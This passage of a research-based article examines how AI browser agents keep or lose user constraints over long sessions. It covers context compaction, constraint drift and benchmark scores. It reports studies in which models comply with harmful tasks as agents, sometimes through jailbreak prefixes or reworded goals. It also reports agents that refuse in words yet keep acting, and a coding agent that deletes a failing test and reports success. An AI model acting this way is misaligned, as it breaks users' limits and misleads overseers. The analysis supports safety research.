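# How AI web agents keep or lose their safety constraints over long sessions

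## How a web agent reads pages and remembers what it has done

An AI web agent is a language model connected to a browser. The user describes a task in ordinary words, and the model carries it out by reading pages, clicking, typing and moving between sites. A language model only produces text, so every web agent also needs a harness, the software that builds the model's input, runs the actions it proposes and manages the record of the session. Users often attach limits to a task, such as "delete nothing until I confirm". The model can follow such a limit only if the limit is still in its input when it acts. Over a long session, that depends largely on how the harness handles pages and history.

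Web agents are now ordinary consumer products. OpenAI launched a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025 and shut it down on August 9, 2026, as IBTimes Australia reported in *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. The company has since moved the same abilities into its Google Chrome extension, which can read the user's open tabs and, in a mode called Work for longer tasks, send messages, fill in forms and download files. Google offers a similar feature in Chrome called auto browse, according to SMARTmania's *ChatGPT nyní umí nahlížet do záložek v prohlížeči* (2026), and Anthropic has a Chrome extension for its model Claude.

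These products have built-in confirmations. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* documentation describes a prompt that appears before the agent uses each new website. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, its extension starts in a mode in which Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when something needs the user's approval. Users can also turn all approvals off. Such settings cover the kinds of action the vendor anticipated, but many of the limits people want are more specific. For example, one of OpenAI's sample requests, quoted in NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Can Now Fill Out Forms And Send Messages In Chrome* (2026), is to fill in a registration form from an event brief but "stop before submitting", and the model receives that limit as a few words in its input.

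The running example is a slightly longer errand. A user's washing machine needs a door seal and a drain pump, so she tells an agent to compare the parts at three online shops and order them. She also sets three standing constraints, which stay in force until she changes or withdraws them. The agent may spend at most $100 in total, may send no message without showing her the draft, and may enter her card details only on the site of the one shop she has named. The agent has to keep track of what it has already ordered, perhaps forty clicks ago, to stay within the $100 limit, and it has to check which site it is on before entering her card details.

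### One turn of the loop

A web agent repeatedly observes a page and acts on it. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of page formats, defines the choice at step *t* as a policy π(aₜ | I, oₜ, (o₀, a₀), …, (oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)). Here aₜ is the next action, I is the system prompt containing the task, oₜ is the current observation (what the agent sees of the page), and the pairs in brackets are the earlier observations and actions. Everything to the right of the bar is the context, meaning all the text and images the model receives at one step. The context window is the maximum size of the context.

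At the start of each turn, the harness assembles the context. It usually begins with a system message, in which the developer lists the permitted actions and explains how to answer. The harness then adds the user's request, the action history (the record of what the agent has done and seen so far) and the current page. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) includes a real observation from a replica of a shopping site. It opens with the goal (find the cheapest item under Electronics and put it in the cart), the last action, a line for any error, and the page's address. The rest is a list of page elements: a link for a charging cable, the text "$7.99", the text "4.3 (820 reviews)", and a button marked "Add to cart" with the identifier a25.

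The model outputs one action, such as click('a25'). The harness checks that element a25 exists on the current page and performs the click. It then reads the resulting page and adds both the click and the page to the record for the next turn. The loop runs until the model marks the task as finished or the session reaches a cap (40 actions for Yin and colleagues, 15 steps for Enomoto and colleagues). The full sequence of observations and actions in a session is called the trajectory.

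The model never touches the browser itself. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, makes the same division between a model that proposes actions and the surrounding software that validates, executes and records them. Even the routine parts of that software matter for safety. Vardanyan (2025), the founder of a company that runs a browser agent, explains in *Building Browser Agents* that a page can redraw after the agent reads it but before it clicks, so the number that identified a "Cancel" button may now identify a "Delete" button. His harness attaches a page version to every identifier and blocks the click if the versions differ.

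Language models are stateless, as *Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) points out, meaning they retain nothing between turns. At step 30, the model has only as much of step 3 as the harness puts back into its context. If the agent "remembers" that it has already spent $62 on a drain pump, either a line about the order is still in the context or the model can work out the amount from other lines that are.

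### Three ways to show a page

A harness can give the model the page's raw HTML, the code the browser works from. HTML is complete but very long. In Vardanyan's example, the code for a single form field, "Total Weight (kg)", runs to more than 100 lines of nested containers and styling.

The browser also keeps an accessibility tree, a structured list of the page's elements that it builds for screen readers. The tree gives each element a role (button, link, heading, text box) and a label, and leaves out the decoration. The same weight field takes up two entries in the tree. The shopping observation above is also an accessibility tree, filtered to what is visible and usable.

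The harness can instead take a screenshot, and the model outputs the point on the image to click. The help page for OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a tool that works this way. This type of agent sees only what is on the screen. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that it may have to scroll to find a button that a text-based agent already has in its list.

Each form leaves out information that an agent may need to stay within the user's limits. Accessibility trees depend on site developers labelling things properly, and they omit whatever a page draws as a picture. If a shop shows its delivery surcharge only inside a banner image, an agent that reads the tree will leave the surcharge out of the total and may exceed the $100 limit without detecting it. Screenshots include the banner, but agents that use them have trouble with small targets. Vardanyan reports agents failing for minutes on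 calendar cells 24 pixels wide. In the screenshot set-up that Yin and colleagues tested, the model also did not get the page's address, so an agent in that set-up has to judge from the page's appearance whether it is on the shop where it may use the card.

The same three models completed far fewer tasks on the unmodified sites when they worked from screenshots, with success rates falling by 21 to 51 percentage points. The screenshots probably don't explain the whole drop, because the models in those runs also weren't shown their last action or any error message. The better choice between the two text forms depends on the model. Enomoto and colleagues tested models on 330 office tasks from the WorkArena benchmark. GPT-5.1 completed 55.8% of them with the accessibility tree and 73.3% with HTML, while the small open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% with the accessibility tree to 27.6% with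 HTML. Developers using stronger models therefore have a reason to give them longer pages.

### Whose words are on the page

A product page contains material from many sources, though it looks like one document. The shop supplies the title, price and delivery terms. Customers add reviews and questions, and an advertising network fills the banners. Separate frames within the page show content from other companies' pages, such as a video, a map, a chat window or a payment form. Human shoppers tell these sources apart by the layout and from experience.

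Very little of that sorting comes through in the text the model gets. In the shopping observation, the price and the review score are neighbouring lines of the same type, static text, and the wording of a review would be another such line. In *Region4Web*, Kwon and Lee (2026) make a related complaint about accessibility trees. A row of similar cards can be a set of separate products or a single showcase of reviews, and the agent has to infer which. They propose labelling each region of the page by its purpose. That would help, although the labels would not identify who wrote the text in each region.

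The vendors warn users about the problem. OpenAI tells users of its Chrome extension to treat page content as "untrusted context". Anthropic advises users to avoid unfamiliar sites and sites with user-generated content from unknown sources. Taken literally, Anthropic's advice rules out most shops with a review section.

Distrust is hard to put into practice because the model receives all its input as one stream of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. Patlan and colleagues split an agent's context into four parts: the user's prompts, external data such as web pages, fixed knowledge, and the history of the interaction. These parts are joined end to end before they reach the model. Special markers show where the system message stops and the user's turn starts, and developers train models to give some turns more weight than others. But the markers are tokens too, and the training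 produces a tendency to treat instructions differently from data. No mechanism in the model enforces the difference the way an operating system stops a program from writing to a protected file.

Some harnesses blur the positions further. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined OpenHands, an agent platform that puts the user's goal in the system prompt and the web page in the user prompt. A stranger's review on that page therefore appears where the user's own words would be in an ordinary chat.

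Many developers label page text as data. For two open-source agents, Patlan and colleagues wrapped outside content in tags, stated explicitly that it was data and not instructions, and added safety guidelines to the system prompt. The agents then refused most simple prompt injections (text in a page that the model takes as an instruction), though the team did not claim complete protection. The label is only more text for the model to interpret. For example, one of the spare-parts shops might have a line under the drain pump that tells visitors to message the seller to reserve stock. A person would easily see that this is an offer, but the model has to infer it from the wording and position of the text. The user's rule about showing drafts first is another passage in the same stream of text.

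### How fast the context fills

Enomoto and colleagues measured an average input of 6,720 tokens per step for GPT-5.1 on WorkArena with the accessibility tree alone. Kwon and Lee got similar figures on WebArena, a benchmark of replica sites that includes a shop and a forum, with 6,116 tokens per observation for GPT-5.1 and 7,158 for DeepSeek-V3.2. HTML takes more than eight times as many tokens. The table uses the WorkArena averages to show how many steps fill a context window if the harness keeps every page.

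| Form of the page | Tokens per step | Steps to fill 200,000 tokens | Steps to fill 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 6,720 | 30 | 149 |
| Tree and screenshot | 7,446 | 27 | 135 |
| HTML | 56,653 | 4 | 18 |

At ten steps per shop, the spare-parts errand takes thirty steps across three shops, which could fill a 200,000-token window even in the compact format. The user's three constraints take up perhaps fifty tokens, or one four-thousandth of the full window.

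Commercial pages may well be larger than these averages. Vardanyan uses a figure of 10,000 tokens per accessibility tree, and at that rate twenty actions use up the 200,000 tokens. *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) reports preliminary measurements from the live web. Across 100 queries, software that fetched the top five search results processed a median of 761 kilobytes of HTML to obtain the 7.1 kilobytes of text that the model used.

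Much of a web agent's accumulated history is repetitive. Kwon and Lee examined recorded tasks on 137 real websites and found that 78% of consecutive actions took place on the same page. In about half of those steps, the page's structure did not change, so a harness that stores every observation in full stores many near-copies. But most models that Enomoto and colleagues tested did better with some history than with none. GPT-5.1's score rose from 55.8% to 58.8% when it could see the nine previous pages, using an average of 39,011 tokens per step. It also scored 58.8% when the harness kept only the changes from page to page, using 13,670 tokens per step.

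A long task eventually outgrows its token budget, and the harness then usually resorts to compaction, replacing older parts of the history with a short summary. Yin and colleagues set their cap at 26,000 tokens, which four pages of the size above would exceed. Past the cap, their harness replaces the oldest turns with a brief summary of facts but always keeps the system prompt and the newest page. Vardanyan's design keeps only the latest page, along with the last 40 to 50 actions in detail. For everything older, it relies on short notes that the model writes as it goes, such as a note that a form went through and the order number was 12345. After 15 actions, his compressed context held about 12,600 tokens, compared with more than 43,000 for the full history. The model no longer has access to anything the notes and summaries omit, which can include a constraint.

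Persistent memory consists of notes that the system keeps after a task ends and retrieves in later ones. OpenAI's Chrome extension can draw on a user's saved memories while it browses if that setting is on, so a preference for one parts shop could come up again months later in an unrelated order. The browser also keeps cookies, small files that let a site recognise a returning visitor, and these can affect later tasks even if the model never reads them. In OpenAI's cloud browser, which runs on the company's servers, a login lasts until the user clears the site's data in the settings, according to the technology site Notebookcheck, so the agent begins the next task already signed in.

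## What it means to keep a constraint for a whole session

In the spare-parts errand, the agent's goal is to buy a door seal and a drain pump, and the user's three limits restrict how it may do that. The limits are standing constraints, so she doesn't have to repeat them when the agent moves to the second shop.

### Constraints, goals, preferences and refusals

One way to tell a constraint from the goal is to check whether the errand stays the same when you remove it. The errand is still to buy the two parts if you drop the $100 limit, but it changes if you drop the drain pump. This test is less clear for a request to "find both parts for under $100", which makes the price part of the goal. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, instead distinguish task requirements from safety constraints by the consequences of failure. An agent that misses a task requirement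 usually produces an incomplete or wrong result and can try again, but breaking a safety constraint can do damage that no later success makes up for. The card rule fits this description well because the user can't take back a card number typed into the wrong site. The $100 limit fits it less well because many shops give refunds.

A preference gives way when something else matters more. If the user prefers original parts, the agent may still choose a copy when the original is out of stock. A constraint doesn't give way, so the agent must not exceed the spending limit by paying $115 for a better pump. Some researchers use these words differently. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026), a test of web agents under business rules, uses "user preferences" for directives that work as constraints, such as asking before submitting a form. It ranks an organisation's rules first, the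 user's directives second and the task instructions last. Under that ranking, an employee who orders parts through a company's agent could lower the company's spending limit but not raise it.

A model's trained refusals apply whether or not anyone mentions them. It may decline to reveal a stranger's social security number even if its context contains no rule about it. Standing constraints, by contrast, mostly concern actions that would otherwise be fine. Ordering a $55 pump is part of a shopping agent's job, and only the user's sentence about the $100 makes it wrong in some circumstances.

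In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) builds a benchmark on the difference between soft rules and hard norms. A soft rule is specific to one user or organisation and exists only in the context. Chen's five examples are bans on emailing outside the company and on emailing in languages other than English, a required channel for status reports, a required region for database operations, and a $100 limit on purchases. A hard norm is one the model was already trained to respect. The four examples are bans on destroying a production database, reading a secret key, disclosing a customer's social security number, and switching off audit logging.

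When Chen replaced the conversation history with a short summary, violations across seven models rose by 50 percentage points for soft rules and by 6 points for hard norms. Violations of the purchase limit, which is close to the one in the errand, rose by 43 points. Among the hard norms, violations rose by 14 points for destroying the database, though that is only three of the 21 runs per task, and did not rise for the social security number. All three of the washing-machine owner's limits are soft, which describes where they are stored and not how much they matter.

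### Rules to do something and rules not to

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) compared requirements with prohibitions by giving models eight rules for their answers during a long software-debugging session. Three rules required the models to begin every answer with a status label, end it with an audit mark and include an incident number. The other five prohibited bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

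At the thirteenth turn, Mistral Large 3 included the incident number in all its answers but used forbidden bullet points in 63% of them. A prohibition requires the model to hold back something it tends to do by default. Violations are also harder to notice, because an operator who checks only for the incident number will conclude that the model is following its instructions. Gamage chose formatting rules because simple text matching can score them, and says nobody has yet tested whether rules about secrets or data fail at the same rate.

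Many practical rules combine a prohibition with a required first step. "Send no message without showing me the draft" forbids sending a message until the user has seen the draft. Shen and colleagues call this a prerequisite rule, and all their test cases are of this type, such as making a backup before deleting a file. An agent breaks such a rule by doing the second step without the first. Of the errand's three limits, only the card rule is a plain prohibition that the agent can apply without checking what happened earlier.

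### Constraint drift

An agent may follow a rule at the start of a session and stop following it later, although nobody has withdrawn it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift, and define it as the loss of a safety constraint's operational force over a trajectory. By their definition, a constraint has operational force if it meets four conditions:

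- It is available when the agent acts.
- It is attached to the authority under which the agent acts.
- The system can compare it with the real effect of the action.
- Someone can reconstruct afterwards why the action went ahead.

The errand could fail to meet any one of these four conditions. A summary might leave out the $100 limit. The agent might treat the user's approval of one order as approval of the next. A button marked "Continue" might place an order, so that the agent compares the limit with the wrong action. Or the session's log might not show which draft the user approved. The fourth condition seems less essential than the others, because an agent with no log could still obey every limit, though nobody could prove that it had.

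Li and colleagues distinguish drift from several better-known failures. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, because the score is a poor measure of what they wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in new situations. In both cases, the system pursues the wrong goal. In drift, the rule was correct and the agent could follow it, but the agent stopped following it. Unlike prompt injection, drift can happen without an attacker, though an attacker can also cause it.

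The difference affects how to diagnose a failure. If restating the rule makes the agent obey again, the rule had probably stopped influencing it. Shen and colleagues therefore count a failure only when the same agent completes the same task safely with the rule restated. If the agent breaks the rule in both cases, the rule never constrained it, so the failure doesn't count as drift.

The categories still overlap. Li and colleagues list five modes of drift: memory, delegated authority, information flow, accountability and the pursuit of task success. Their example of the last is a coding agent that deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests pass, which many researchers would call reward hacking. They write about systems in which several agents pass work to each other, so delegation drift is less relevant to a single agent in a browser, but memory drift applies directly. In their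 example of memory drift, a rule against deleting files outside one folder becomes an instruction to "clean up irrelevant files".

Li and colleagues also address the objection that many instructions are too vague to track. "Be careful with this data," for example, doesn't specify what would break it. They answer that a constraint needs a checkable form only when it determines whether a critical action may go ahead, and that people can review the rest. The errand's limits are all specific enough to check if the agent has the right facts.

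### When one action is not enough to judge

The agent can apply the card rule using only the address of the current page, but to apply the $100 limit it must add the price of each new order to what it has already spent and check that the total is $100 or less. Suppose it orders a door seal for $60 at one shop and later finds a drain pump for $55 at another. Each order passes if the agent checks it alone, but together they cost $115. An agent that can see the limit may therefore still break it if it has lost track of the first order.

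*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Google system for checking agents' actions, treats a policy as a test of the whole trajectory. In its example, a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent her money last week. A list of permitted tools would have to include reading the transaction history and sending money, so it would allow a payment of any amount to anyone. The right recipient and amount are known only after the agent reads the history, so what it may do next depends on what it has already done and seen.

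The record has to include what the agent saw as well as what it did. *Stateful CARS* (2026) states formally that two histories with identical actions but different observations can allow different next steps. If the log records only that the agent clicked "Place order" at the first shop, the agent can't tell whether it has $40 or $70 left. If a later page shows that the shop cancelled the order, the $55 pump is within the limit after all.

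Other rules govern the order of actions. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a customer-service agent that must confirm a customer's identity before it opens her order. In one test, the agent opened the order and disclosed its details before confirming her identity. Opening an order is routine, and it was a violation here only because the identity check had not come first. The team found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, two leading models of 2025, scored 77.4% and 83.7% for conformance to such rules with no outside check on their actions. Some of the rules depended on facts outside the session's record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account, although she had paid by credit card and its system prompt prohibited this. To apply that rule, an agent has to look up how the customer paid.

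With some rules, a violation can't be confirmed until the session ends. If the user had asked for a copy of the receipt after each order, each order would oblige the agent to send one, but it could do so later. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) treats such an obligation as pending until the agent meets it, and as broken if the session ends first. A monitor can block an order that would take the total over $100, but it can't block a failure to send a receipt, because there is no action to stop.

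To obey a rule that depends on its earlier actions, the agent needs an accurate record of those actions as well as the rule itself, but the harness may have shortened that record.

### How small risks add up

Long sessions give an agent more chances to break a rule. A safety-critical opportunity is a step where the agent could break a standing constraint, such as when it places an order, sends a message or fills in a payment form. Most clicks are not safety-critical opportunities. The errand might take thirty steps and include eight such opportunities.

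Shen and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that an agent breaks a rule at least once over n opportunities. They assume that, whatever has happened so far, an agent that has not yet broken a rule has a probability of at least ε of breaking one at the next opportunity. Its probability of getting through each opportunity safely, given that it has broken no rule before, is therefore at most 1 − ε. The probability that it is still safe after n opportunities is the product of these n probabilities, which is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one violation is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

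If ε is 1%, the bound is about 8% for the errand's eight opportunities, 18% for 20 and 63% for 100. The bound holds even if the agent's decisions depend on each other, as long as the minimum risk applies after every safe history.

The minimum can also change from one opportunity to the next. If it is εₖ at opportunity k, the same argument gives Sₙ ≤ (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ). Since 1 − x is never more than exp(−x), this product is at most exp(−(ε₁ + … + εₙ)). If the sum of the minimums grows without limit, the chance of staying safe shrinks to zero, so a violation is eventually certain. This can happen even if the risk keeps falling. For example, if the risk at opportunity k is 1/(k + 1), the chance of staying safe through n opportunities is 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero.

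A risk that falls faster can leave an agent with a chance of never failing, even though some risk remains at every opportunity. Suppose the risk at opportunity k, given a safe past, is exactly 1/(k + 1)², so that it starts at 1/4 and then drops to 1/9 and 1/16. The chance of getting through opportunity k is then k(k + 2)/(k + 1)². When these fractions are multiplied together, most of the terms cancel, leaving a chance of (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)) of getting through all n opportunities. That chance is 75% after the first opportunity and falls towards 50% but never below it, so the agent has an even chance of never failing. Shen and colleagues make the same point with a risk that halves each time, and they describe their result as a sufficient condition, not a proof that every agent must eventually fail.

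The risk could fall if a harness repeats the rules at intervals or resets the context. It could drop to zero if the harness withdraws the agent's access to the card once both parts are ordered, since the agent then has no further chance to overspend.

A larger difficulty is estimating ε from data. A benchmark might show that agents break a rule at 1% of opportunities, but that is an average, and the bound requires a minimum risk that holds at every opportunity. Suppose that 95% of sessions carry no risk, while in the other 5% the agent has lost the rule and breaks it with a probability of 20% at each opportunity. A test of the first opportunity would show a violation rate of 1%, the same as if every session carried a 1% risk. Over a longer session, the chance of at least one violation can't exceed 5% if only those sessions are vulnerable, but it keeps rising if every session carries the 1%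 risk. The table compares this chance in the two cases.

| Opportunities | Risk of 1% every time | Risk of 1/(k + 1)² | 5% of sessions vulnerable, 20% risk each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| 20 | 18% | 48% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 5.0% |

Chen's results suggest that sessions do differ in this way. The agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but broke it in 38% of the runs where the summary dropped it. However, the total levels off only if safe sessions stay safe. A long session may be summarized many times, and each summary could drop the rule, so the share of vulnerable sessions may grow with length. Researchers can't extend a failure rate from short tests to long sessions without knowing which of these patterns applies.

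### Counting only tasks completed within the rules

Most web-agent benchmarks score whether the agent finished the task. An agent that bought both parts for $115 would get full marks. Levy and colleagues propose a stricter score, Completion under Policy, or CuP. Each task gets a 1 only if the agent completed it and broke none of the rules attached to it, and otherwise a 0:

CuP = C × 1[V = 0]

C is 1 for a completed task and 0 for an incomplete one, V is the number of violations, and the bracket is 1 when V is 0. The overall score is the average across tasks. An agent can't do well by refusing everything, since an unfinished task also scores 0.

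ST-WebAgentBench applies this score to 375 tasks in working copies of three business applications: GitLab for software projects, SuiteCRM for customer records, and the back office of an online shop. The tasks carry 3,057 rules between them. Levy and colleagues chose six categories of rule after reviewing past incidents and consulting ten people in senior roles at businesses:

- **User consent:** ask before an irreversible step, such as deleting a customer record.
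- **Boundary and scope:** stay out of areas such as the security pages.
- **Strict execution:** don't invent data or do more than the task calls for.
- **Hierarchy:** put the organisation's rules above the user's, for example by keeping a new project private when the user asks for a public one.
- **Robustness and security:** ignore instructions hidden in a form field and protect private data.
- **Error handling:** report a fault or a missing detail instead of guessing.

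Software checks the recorded trajectory against each rule. Some checks look at a single action, such as a visit to a forbidden address, while others count actions or look for a required sequence. The consent check tests whether the agent sent the user a suitable question before it acted.

The three agents tested completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but completed only 15.0% without breaking a rule. About 38% of the completed tasks therefore involved at least one violation.

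| Agent | Completed | Completed within the rules | Within the rules in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 33.8% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26.0% | 15.0% | 3.0% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 2.0% |

AgentWorkflowMemory, which learns routines from earlier tasks, completed the most tasks but skipped a required question to the user 37 times, compared with 4 times for WorkArena-Legacy. WebVoyager has the smallest gap between the first two columns. Levy and colleagues attribute this to its weak performance, because it seldom got far enough for the rules to apply.

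The paper attributes the low figures in the last column to small failure rates compounding over repeated attempts, but that can't be the whole explanation. The first two columns count a success in any of three attempts. AgentWorkflowMemory succeeds at least once on 20% of tasks. If every task were equally hard for it and the attempts were independent, it would succeed all three times on about 0.04% of tasks, but the actual figure is 5%. Its successes must be concentrated in certain tasks, so a single average rate is a poor description of its performance. The paper also states that the suite ran once per agent, which is hard to reconcile with a best-of-three score.

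CuP fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with more than five, while the completion rate hardly changed. Levy and colleagues conclude that agents lack robust ways of handling several constraints at once. But the agents may simply have had more rules to break, without getting worse at keeping any one of them, and this simpler explanation fits the results about as well. If the completion rate was near 24% throughout, agents kept to the rules in about 75% of completed tasks with one rule and about 29% of those with more than five. An agent with a 75% chance of keeping each rule, independently of the others, would keep all of five rules 24% of the time.

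An agent that fails harmlessly gets the same score of 0 as one that fails after deleting a customer's record, so Levy and colleagues also report violations separately for each category. Because the simulated user approves every request, the benchmark tests whether an agent asks for permission but not whether it stops when permission is denied.

All three agents ran on gpt-4o, a model from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to the agents people use in 2026. Levy and colleagues also attached the full list of active rules to every observation, so every violation they recorded happened with the rules in the model's current input. This made one part of the job easier than in an ordinary session, where an agent may have to recall a rule from an earlier page or a summary.

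## Why a model that refuses in chat may comply as a web agent

Models that refuse a harmful request in chat often attempt it when they control a browser. This happens even though trained refusals should be a web agent's most durable limits, since nobody needs to write them into the context. In these cases the harmful request comes from the user and the pages are harmless, so this isn't prompt injection. If the agent set-up alone weakens trained limits, it may also weaken limits that a user types in, though the studies in this section mostly tested the trained kind.

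### The gap between chat and browser

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) measured the gap with BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks. Their paper, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, first appeared in October 2024 as *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*. In 47 tasks, the user asks for harmful content, such as a defamatory post. In the other 53, the user asks for a harmful series of actions, such as repeated attempts to log in to someone else's account. Each task also has a chat version. For example, the user in chat asks for an email that talks someone into revealing their social security number, and the user in the browser version asks the agent to write that email to a particular address. Most tasks run on imitation websites so that nothing reaches real people.

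GPT-4o did worst of the eight models, attempting 12% of the harmful requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent. Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 22%, those on o1-preview 13%, and those on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 about 10% each. These figures count attempts, not successes, and GPT-4o graded them, making some errors in both directions.

### Adding the parts one at a time

Chiang and colleagues investigated which parts of the agent cause the gap. They took ten BrowserART requests and gave each one three times to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, first as a bare chat model and then with parts of the OpenHands agent added. The sample requests in their appendix start with a jailbreak prefix, a passage meant to get a model past its refusals. This one claims that the model's actions affect nobody. The experiment therefore shows how well refusals withstand a jailbreak attempt, not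 how the agent responds to a plain request.

Human graders sorted the responses into five grades. In a clear refusal, the model refuses and stops. In a soft refusal, it refuses at some point but still takes at least one action. In a non-refusal, it never refuses. Some non-refusals contain a complete harmful plan, and in some of those the model carries out the plan. The table shows numbers of runs, calculated from the published percentages.

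| Set-up (30 runs each) | Clear refusals | Harmful plans | Harms completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 30 (100%) | 0 | no browser |
| + goal in the system message | 28 (93.3%) | 2 | no browser |
| + step-by-step actions | 22 (73.3%) | 8 | no browser |
| + action history and page observations (the full agent) | 16 (53.3%) | 10 | 10 |
| Full agent, goal not reworded | 20 (66.7%) | 10 | 10 |
| Full agent on real websites | 3 (10.0%) | 9 | 1 |

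Putting the goal in the system message keeps it in the model's context throughout a session, but Chiang and colleagues suspect it also makes refusals less likely, because safety training mostly covers requests in the user's turn. Moving the goal there reduced refusals by only two, though, and both could have come from the same request.

Asking for one action at a time reduced refusals by another six. Clicking "Compose" or entering an address looks harmless in isolation, so a model that works step by step may not recognize what the steps add up to. When the model planned all its actions at once, it refused 25 times, so half of this drop came from asking for browser actions at all and half from asking for them one at a time.

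When the goal was not in the system message, the model refused all 30 times, whichever way the experimenters asked for actions. The parts therefore interact, and how much of the compliance is attributed to each one depends on the order in which the experimenters add them.

Adding the action history and page observations reduced refusals by another six, but harmful plans rose only from eight to ten. In most of the extra runs without a refusal, the agent began to act but never worked out how to do the harm.

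### How strong the evidence is

The last step, a fall of 20 percentage points from 22 clear refusals to 16, may be due to chance. If all 60 runs were independent, the probability of a gap at least this large by chance alone would be 0.18 (Fisher's exact test). An approximate 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from −4 to 44 points, which includes zero.

The runs weren't independent, because each request was run three times in each set-up. The published totals don't show how the lost refusals are spread over the ten requests, and depending on that spread, they could be nearly worthless or fairly convincing as evidence. If two requests went from three refusals to none and the other eight didn't change, a sign test, which counts only how many requests moved in each direction, gives a p-value of 0.5. If six requests lost one refusal each and the other four didn't change, the p-value is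 0.03.

The evidence for the overall fall from 30 refusals to 16 is stronger. The bare model refused every time, so no request can have gained refusals, and the 14 lost refusals must come from at least five requests. A sign test then gives a p-value of at most 0.06, or 0.002 if all ten requests lost at least one refusal. So the study gives better evidence that the whole set-up weakened GPT-4o's refusals than that any single part did.

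The choice of requests also seems to matter a lot. Kumar and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4o and the same platform as Chiang and colleagues, with a similar prefix. Their agent attempted 94 of the 100 tasks, while Chiang's clearly refused more than half the time. The two teams also graded differently, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the requests.

### Reworded goals and real websites

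A language model in the harness rewords the user's goal before it reaches the agent's model. In one of Chiang and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to email a man and persuade him to share his social security number. The reworded goal is to visit the email site, summarise what it does and check whether it has a tool for writing emails. This leaves out the harmful request, so the agent's model has nothing to refuse.

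Switching off the rewording raised clear refusals from 16 to 20 but left completed harms at 10. All four extra refusals came from runs that had done no harm, so counting only refusals would overstate the danger of rewording in this test. Rewording could also remove a standing constraint. For example, "order two parts for at most $100" might become "order two parts".

Chiang and colleagues found that the agent was more compliant on real sites than on mock-ups. They had expected the opposite, because a model that recognises a site as fake may treat its actions there as having no consequences. On real sites the agent clearly refused only three times out of 30, but it completed only one harmful task, compared with ten on the mock-ups. It had more trouble navigating the larger and messier pages. This difficulty is poor protection because it shrinks as agents get better at using websites.

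### Refusing and then acting anyway

In seven of the 30 runs on real sites, the agent gave a soft refusal, typically apologising and declining but then carrying on with the task. Chiang and colleagues saw this mostly after something had gone wrong, such as a failed login or a button the agent couldn't find.

In several logs, Kumar and colleagues found agents that refused a task in words but kept working on it. In one, an agent based on o1-preview repeatedly declined to help someone answer another man's security question, then clicked on the question to see whether it could pick an easier one. They suggest that refusal training may reward the wording of a refusal without teaching the model to abandon the task.

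The harness contributes to the problem because its loop keeps running after a refusal unless the model also ends the task. The model then gets another page and another request for an action, whereas in chat a refusal ends the exchange. A harness could treat any refusal as a stop, but this would sometimes end a legitimate task.

Newer models still do this. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mock tools for looking up and exporting sensitive records. Most of their scenarios used jailbreak techniques. All six models sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused in their final message, and 219 such cases remained even when the system message told the models to check that each action was authorised. Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound, because in four of the six fields tested, any call to a data tool counted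 as forbidden, even if the model looked up a record and then declined to reveal it.

In browser tests for the *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), GPT-5.1 often carried out harmful actions and refused afterwards. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, found that agents refused markedly more often over a whole task than at its first step. A late refusal can still prevent some harm, depending on what the agent has already done. For example, an agent that has gathered a person's address can still refuse to post it.

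### Does a longer context explain it?

Chiang and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the history and pages reduced refusals. The longer context may make a harmful request harder to pick out, complex pages may give the model more to process, and changing pages may lead it to revise its earlier decisions. The experiment added all three at once, so it can't separate their effects.

Other evidence counts against prompt length as the main cause, at least for moderate lengths. When Kumar and colleagues put the code of a Wikipedia page, about 25,000 tokens, before their chat requests, only Gemini 1.5 of the eight models became more compliant.

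Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested much longer contexts. They used AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, which is about what thirty web pages in compact form would take up. With random tokens placed after the task, the four models changed in different ways:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens.
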